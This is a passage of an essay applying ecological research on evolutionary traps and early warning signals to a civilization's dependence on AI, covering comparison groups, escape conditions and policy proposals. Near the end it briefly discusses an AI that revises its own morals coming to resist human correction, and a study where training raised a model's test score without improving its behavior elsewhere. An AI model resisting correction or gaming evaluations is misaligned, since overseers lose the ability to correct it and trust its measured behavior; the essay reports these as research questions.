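Using the method to predict a collapse is harder. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested it on temperature records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With readings every 20 minutes, growing variance scored 0.53 and growing persistence 0.38. A fall in average temperature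 scored highest, at 0.66, but with only ten hives even that could be luck.

Their simulations suggest one reason. A simulated colony approaching collapse gave no reliable signal in a year of data, however often the researchers sampled it. In a record of 10,000 days, the signal became clear after about 1,600 days, far too late to help a beekeeper. The researchers were also applying a delicate test to temperature, an imperfect guide to a colony's strength.

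### Traps that give no such warning

Critical slowing down works best as a warning sign when conditions worsen gradually and the population has time to adjust. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems (2026)* lists other ways for a system to collapse. A large random fluctuation or a single shock can push it out of a state that is still stable, or conditions can change faster than it can adjust. At Schneider's Meadow, the grass grew over the plantains within about a year and a half of the cattle leaving. The checkerspots have roughly one generation a year, so even with a perfect record of their numbers, there would have been almost no time to detect slower recovery.

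Fast change makes warning signs harder to detect, even when a population is heading for a threshold. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* reports simulations in which fast change shortened the record available for analysis and altered how the population behaved before it collapsed. The same problem could arise with AI, since a society might adopt a new system within a few years but have only annual figures for well-being.

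The signal can also be misleading. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model of prey whose numbers fluctuate chaotically. As predators take more prey, the fluctuations become smaller, until a slight further increase in predation wipes the prey out. In other models, recovery slows before a smooth change that does no sudden damage.

A more basic limitation for a civilization is that slow recovery warns that a state may be about to end, while a trap can be a bad state that lasts, as it was for many of the populations that Fletcher and colleagues simulated. A regime whose AI systems enforced its constitution might recover from every protest or disaster within days. It would look healthy by this test, even though its quick recovery would make it hard to change.

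Nobody could check the method against earlier cases, either. Dai and colleagues had dozens of yeast populations at each dilution and could let some of them die, but a worldwide trap involving AI would be the first of its kind. Lohmann (2026) makes the same point about the climate in *Predicting tipping points*. Forecasters of earthquakes and market crashes can test their methods on past events, but nobody has a record of earlier climates that tipped because of human emissions.

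Uniformity might even hide the warning signs. *Network resilience (2020)*, a review, describes experiments on groups of connected yeast populations. Variation usually increased as the groups approached collapse, but it hardly rose in an extreme case where researchers completely mixed ten populations every day. Mixing probably averaged out the separate populations' ups and downs. A closely connected world might similarly look steady until it was in serious trouble.

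### The missing comparison group

A globally uniform civilization would have no comparison group to help it confirm that it was in a trap. Without one, it would be as hard to establish that people preferred the way they lived as that it harmed them. For example, if everyone relied on the same AI systems because no alternatives remained, their use would not show that they preferred those systems.

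Biologists call a situation a trap only if a better option is available, so a civilization that had eliminated all its alternatives would no longer count as trapped, however badly it was doing. Robertson and Blumstein write that managers should still help animals that have no better option, by improving their habitat or providing alternatives, and the same would apply to people.

Researchers are already losing comparison groups on a small scale. METR's first study, using data from early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In its second study, which began that August, 57 developers proposed more than 800 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned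 to be done without AI.

Among developers who had been in the first study, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the result unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most. Missing comparisons could also hide a harm if the people most dependent on AI were the ones who refused to work without it. Lower pay also contributed to the refusals, since METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50.

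*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* warns that members of a control group, who are meant to work without AI, may use it secretly or be affected by colleagues who use it. More broadly, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research (2025)* warns that the use of language models by participants in online studies is becoming harder to detect, so studies meant to measure human thought may partly measure machine output.

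### What could serve instead

While some groups use a technology less than others, they can serve as a comparison. TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key* describes a study of 18,989 scientific abstracts published between 2019 and 2026. After AI writing tools became popular in late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 in computational linguistics, but only from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics, which the researchers used as a control group. Subtracting the rise of 0.4 in mathematics from the rise of 12.1 in computational linguistics leaves 11.7, a rough estimate of AI's effect.

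The subtraction removes any writing trend that affected both fields equally. It gives the wrong answer if computational linguists would have changed their vocabulary more than mathematicians anyway. The comparison also covers only vocabulary, so a study of harm would need to compare something that matters more, such as errors or discoveries.

Researchers can make the same calculation by comparing regions that adopt a system at different times. Countries differ in wealth, law and much else, but other explanations would become less likely if the same change followed adoption in many of them at different dates. A government could improve the comparison by randomly choosing which schools or offices received a system first. But if one region started three years before another and a harm took twenty years to appear, researchers would detect it only after the second region had used the system for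 seventeen years. And regions with different habits may still depend on models from the same few companies.

People who don't use AI could serve as a longer-lasting comparison group, but they are becoming fewer. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from roughly half in April 2025 to 38% in November. Abstainers also differ from users. According to Pew Research Center, about three-quarters of adults aged 65 and older never use chatbots, so comparing the two groups without accounting for age would largely mean comparing the young with the old. Researchers can compare people of the same age, but a thirty-year-old who avoids chatbots may differ from other thirty-year-olds in ways that no survey records.

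Abstainers also live among users. Suppose an AI system directly lowers its users' well-being by two points, and lowers everyone's by another five by weakening schools and public debate. Users lose seven points and abstainers lose five, so comparing the two groups would show only the two-point difference. Whole communities that abstain together, with their own schools and customs, might avoid more of the shared harm. But they would also differ from their neighbors in more ways, as the Amish do, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

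Each of these comparisons can mislead for a different reason, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence than any one result. Robertson and Hutto similarly recommend combining several lines of evidence when studying animals, with experiments where researchers can still run them, because an early arrival date or a faithful return to a site can have an explanation other than a trap.

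## How traps are escaped

Proving that a trap exists is not enough to escape it. Some animals learn to avoid traps, some populations evolve different preferences, and sometimes people remove the trap. Together, the requirements for these three routes suggest what a civilization would need to escape a trap of its own.

### Learning from a mistake

Almost all animals can learn, but many don't learn to avoid traps. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* explains why. To learn from a trap, an animal has to perceive the cue, survive its response, observe the outcome and connect the outcome to what it did, and any of these steps can fail.

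Fathead minnows in murky water cannot see a new predator well enough to learn to avoid it. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, eat poisonous cane toads. A quoll that survives eating a small toad then avoids large ones too, but one that starts with a large toad may die. Female frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so a mother may not see her tadpoles die if the pond now dries up too early. An animal that catches a disease from a companion may be unable to connect the illness with the meeting.

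An option that has been unreliable is also hard to give up. Suppose a feeding place used to be empty half the time. Four empty days in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so an animal has little reason to leave. If the place had been empty only one day in twenty, two empty days in a row would happen by chance 0.25% of the time. Animals are more likely to follow a cue that has been reliable, but its failure is also easier to notice.

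Some choices come only once in a lifetime. A fish that spawns once and dies cannot use what it learns to choose a better place next time, although other fish might learn by watching it.

An animal that undervalues a good option has to try it now and then to discover its mistake. Models of animal behavior predict that an animal benefits from trying unfamiliar options when they are sometimes very good, when it loses little by trying them and when conditions change at a moderate pace. If conditions change too fast, what the animal learns is soon out of date, and it rarely needs to check when they hardly change.

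### Gannets that follow fishing boats

A bad option is especially hard to unlearn when it is rewarding. Cape gannets, seabirds of southern Africa, eat sardines and anchovies, but they also eat the waste that trawler crews throw overboard. The waste is easy to get and keeps an adult alive, but it has only about half the energy of their natural prey. *Junk food for gannets* (Kaplan, 2008) describes a study by David Grémillet and colleagues of what 444 gannets had regurgitated. Waste made up more than 70% of their diet from May to September. The researchers estimated that chicks were getting 29% less energy than they needed. Breeding success fell from 0.42 chicks per nest in one season to 0.02 in the next.

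*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* concludes that the gannets are trapped, because escaping would require them to learn to avoid something that seems rewarding. Later tracking studies cast doubt on this. *Are Cape gannets dependent upon fishery waste?* (Tew Kai, Benhamou and colleagues, 2013) compared the movements of breeding gannets and trawlers in three years. The birds followed trawlers closely only in 2005, when sardines and anchovies were scarcest. *Radar detectors carried by Cape gannets reveal surprisingly few fishing vessel encounters* (Grémillet, Collet and colleagues, 2019) reports that of 20 birds fitted in 2017 with devices that detect ships' radar, only five spent long near a vessel. All 14 food samples from that season were saury, a wild fish that South African fleets do not target, and the chicks grew well.

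Breeding gannets therefore seem to eat waste only when they can find nothing better, so in 2005 they may have been short of food rather than trapped. But Kaplan reports that the sardines and anchovies had moved to South Africa's eastern shores and the gannets had not followed, perhaps because they return to the same nest sites every year. If they could have bred successfully farther east, their attachment to the old colony trapped them, and the waste may have helped keep them there.

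### Moths that fly less to light

A population can also escape a trap by evolving, without any individual learning. Street lamps draw moths away from food and mates and expose them to predators, and moths in European cities seem to have begun evolving to escape this trap.

*Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations* (Altermatt and Ebert, 2016) describes an experiment on spindle ermine moths from ten populations, some from places that had been brightly lit for decades and others from places with dark skies. The researchers collected the moths as caterpillars, raised them under the same conditions, and tested almost 1,050 adults, according to the University of Basel's *City Moths Avoid the Light* (2016). They released the moths at one end of a large cage with a light trap at the other, and counted how many it had caught after eight hours. The response to light was 30% weaker in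 the moths from brightly lit places.

The difference is probably inherited, since the moths shared an upbringing, but the caterpillars had hatched outdoors, so their mothers' condition or their own first days could have affected them. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, later measured 680 of the same moths. City males' wings were 3.9% smaller in area than country males', and city females had slightly narrower wings than country females. Moths with smaller wings were less likely to fly to the lamp, though the evidence for this was weaker in males.

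So the city moths may just fly less, and may still mistake lamps for something useful. Flying less would protect them from lamps but make it harder to find food and colonize new places, and plants might lose pollinators. Van de Schoot and colleagues add that scattered urban habitats can favor insects that stay put, so the lamps may not be the only cause. People who avoided a harmful technology by giving up everything connected with it would similarly lose useful things along with the harmful one.

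### What wildlife managers can change

When animals cannot escape by themselves, people can sometimes change the trap. Robertson and Blumstein describe several ways to do so.

| What managers change | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The false cue | White grids on solar panels | 10 to 26 times fewer insects attracted |
| The harm | Fishing closures for African penguins | Population growth up by as much as 1% a year |
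| Access | Moving cut timber away from egg-laying bark beetles | Reproductive success up by an estimated 5% to 23% |
| The alternative | Lamps at the base of a bridge | Water insects stay near the river and lay their eggs there |

The grids change only how the panels look to an insect. The redesigned beer bottle worked the same way, and the beetles did not have to learn anything.

Florida's protection of sea turtles is the largest example. Lamps near the beach create a trap by drawing hatchlings inland, and they make good beaches an undervalued resource by deterring females from nesting there. Since the early 2000s, the state's wildlife commission has promoted shaded lamps and longer wavelengths that turtles cannot see. More than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations, and the electricity company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. Counts of green turtle nests have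 risen a hundredfold.

Robertson and Blumstein credit this increase to the lighting program together with other conservation work, so the lighting program's effect alone is unknown. Green turtles take decades to mature, so few hatchlings saved in the program's first years could have been nesting by 2014, when the review reporting the increase appeared. But darker beaches could have attracted more adult females sooner.

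The penguin closures had a smaller effect. Young African penguins swim to feeding grounds that overfishing has emptied, and the population in South Africa has shrunk by 5.6% a year since 1978, which halves it every 12 years. In *Bayesian inference reveals positive but subtle effects of experimental fishery closures*, Sherley, Barham and colleagues (2018) estimated that the closures would add one percentage point to the population's annual growth. It would still shrink, but would take about 15 years to halve. In a correction published in 2021, they reported that a coding error had made their results on chick condition and survival look more precise than they were.

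On Robben Island, about 66% of chicks survived with the fishing closure and 47% without it, according to The Conversation's *Endangered African penguins on the rebound but not yet in the clear*. But the closures are near breeding colonies, so they help parents feed their chicks but don't restore the distant waters where young penguins go hungry. Closures also have to be in the right places, and *Commercial fishery no-take zones for African penguins minimize fisheries losses* found that the zones it assessed would do little good at five of the six largest South African colonies. In March 2025, conservation groups and the fishing industry settled on new zones around six colonies, which a court made binding (BirdLife South Africa, 2025). The zones will last ten years, according to GroundUp's *Court limits fishing to protect African Penguins*.

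### Five conditions, applied to AI

An animal can learn its way out of a trap only if it can see the outcome of its choice and gets another chance to choose. Selection can free a population without either condition, but only if some members have a different preference. Learning and selection also both require that a better option still exists and that there is enough time to reach it. A civilization that wanted to correct itself would need much the same things, though people can sometimes use foresight instead of experience.

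AI could help most by making outcomes visible. AI systems could search school, medical and economic records for harms that nobody had thought to look for, and forecast a policy's effects. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models by how much they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. He also warns that AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims, leaving people unsure which systems to trust. Seeing a harm is also not enough if people can't identify its cause. If chatbots in schools lowered students' results only after five years, parents and officials could blame phones, budgets or a new curriculum.

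People get repeated chances with most uses of AI. A student who learned nothing from an essay written with AI can write the next one without help. But a civilization may have only one chance to decide who controls the first AI that far surpasses people, if whoever controls it can lock in their own values. The civilization can still experiment on a small scale first, and MacAskill thinks realistic simulations could compare ways of making collective decisions before a new institution adopts one. But the simulation would itself be a proxy, and its designers would have to know how people behave in conditions nobody has experienced.

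Variety gives a society examples to copy. AI makes some experiments easier. For example, a village school could design its own curriculum with a chatbot's help. But if a thousand schools used the same model, their curricula could differ and still share that model's faults. Comparing the schools would then show which curriculum worked best, but not what was wrong with all of them.

Alternatives may disappear even if nobody opposes them. The gannets could switch to saury even if none had eaten one the year before, because the fish were still there. But people lose a skill when they stop practicing it. Suppose a hospital spends 2% of its budget each year keeping doctors in practice at working without AI. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of failing badly, and a failure without this fallback would cost five years' budget, the expected loss each year is 5% of the budget. The fallback is worth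 the money if it prevents most of that loss. But in 99 years out of 100, a rival hospital that saved the 2% would look better managed. Competition could therefore eliminate the fallback even if every manager understood its value, which would be a social trap.

Finally, people have to act before the alternative is gone. Roughly,

*time to notice* + *time to agree* + *time to change* < *time until the alternative is lost*.

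Suppose people need 5 years to notice a problem, 10 to agree on a remedy and 5 to carry it out, and the alternative to the harmful practice lasts 25 years. They escape with five years to spare. If AI halves the time needed to notice the problem and carry out the remedy, but also spreads the harmful practice so quickly that the alternative lasts only 12 years, the response takes 15 years and comes too late. AI would have to speed up agreement as well, and better information may not help people who want different things agree sooner.

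### A civilization has no outside manager

Florida's officials could fix the beach lights that lured turtle hatchlings inland because the lights did not lure people. Nobody is outside a whole civilization in that way, but one part of a society can use the same kinds of intervention on another. A regulator could require chatbots to flatter less, which would weaken a false cue. A school could choose an AI tutor that makes students work through a problem, which would improve the outcome, or hold exams where AI is unavailable, which would block access. A town could pay for places where lonely people can meet, which would improve the alternative to an AI companion.

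However, regulators and teachers use AI too, and may share the preference that needs correcting. They also answer to people who like things as they are. Robertson and Blumstein report that Florida's lighting rules have loopholes and that some property owners have been hard to persuade. Those owners only had to change their lamps for the sake of another species. Persuading people to give up something they enjoy, on the grounds that they are wrong to enjoy it, will probably be harder, and sometimes the people asking will be wrong.

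### The Stockholm group's five capacities

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues propose five capacities that would help humanity escape global traps: recognizing traps and setting goals for leaving them, measuring progress and looking ahead, reorganizing institutions, preparing for surprises, and handling conflict.

Recognition and measurement would make outcomes more visible, but the group's examples show that this is not enough. Governments recognize many of the dangers in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but the 17 goals have no clear priorities, countries can choose the ones that suit them, and nobody penalizes inaction. Economists have developed broader measures of prosperity, but most institutions still use the old ones. Animals have a similar difficulty. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, an animal finds it harder to switch to a different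 cue than to learn that a familiar cue now means the opposite. Replacing economic growth as a guide to policy would require a switch to new cues.

To prepare for surprises, the group recommends variety, spare capacity and institutions that people can quickly rearrange, all of which would preserve alternatives. The capacity to handle conflict addresses social traps, which the five conditions leave out. The group's example is climate negotiations, where poorer countries gain little in the short run from quick action if it slows their growth. These capacities fit the conditions well, except that none of them directly provides more time. But they are untested aims. The study does not compare societies with more of these capacities to societies with fewer, so it can't show how much any of them helps.

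### Keeping choices open

MacAskill's proposals are more specific, although he expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful. One is that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly suggested to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join.

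An expiry date turns a single choice into a repeated one, but it doesn't supply the other conditions for escaping a trap. If a country let AI run its courts for 20 years and trained no new judges, the law could expire with nobody able to take over. Twenty years might also be too long. If technology began to change ten times as fast, 20 years would bring as much change as 200 years do now. MacAskill therefore suggests that laws could instead expire after AI systems had performed a certain amount of computation.

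He also wants to delay decisions that may be irreversible, such as who owns resources in space. Countries could agree now on limits that would take effect only if the space economy grew to 1% of Earth's. Governments might accept such limits more easily before they restrict anyone, but might also abandon them once they take effect.

Slowing AI development would give people more time to notice problems and agree on remedies. But countries face a social trap, because any that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. MacAskill thinks the United States and China could still cooperate, because neither government would welcome an economy that doubled every six months and each would probably detect the other's cheating. A country with a large lead could also pause without falling behind. But the same lead might let it dominate everyone else, so relying on such a lead could itself cause lock-in.

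Delay harms people if what they are putting off is good for them. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, because of distrust, bureaucracy and the usual slowness in adopting new tools. People could first test such advice on decisions that are easy to reverse.

### Training AI toward what people would endorse

Developers could also train AI systems to serve the values people endorse on reflection instead of their immediate preferences. MacAskill compares an AI adviser that serves only its user's narrow interests to a president's yes-man. A better adviser would push back. He thinks it is safer to give an AI a good way of reasoning about morality than a fixed set of moral views, because an AI whose reasoning is slightly faulty may still discover its error, while one with slightly faulty views is likely to defend them.

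He doubts that companies will do this, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy. Safety is another reason for restraint, since an AI that revises its own morals might come to resist correction by people. Developers may have to limit its moral independence to keep control of it.

Anthropic took a position on this trade-off in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which introduced a text it uses to train Claude. The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance and accepts users' reliance on Claude when they would endorse it on reflection. By this standard, Claude could write the code for someone who only wants a working program, but should teach more when someone wants to become a programmer. When aims conflict, the constitution generally puts safety first, which includes not undermining human oversight, because a model's values may be flawed without anyone knowing.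 Oversight should then give people another chance to correct the model if its training goes wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether such training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas that was very different from the training. Training on the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behavior in separate audits. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since the test score no longer indicated how the model behaved elsewhere. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts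 to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

These studies measured how the models behaved, not whether users, after thinking it over, were glad of the help they got. A developer could ask them this weeks after a conversation instead of at the end, which would give regrets time to appear. That would identify the person whose message to a partner had started a quarrel, but not the person who had come to believe in a conspiracy and still did. The developer would therefore also need to check some of the answers against facts that do not depend on the user's opinion.
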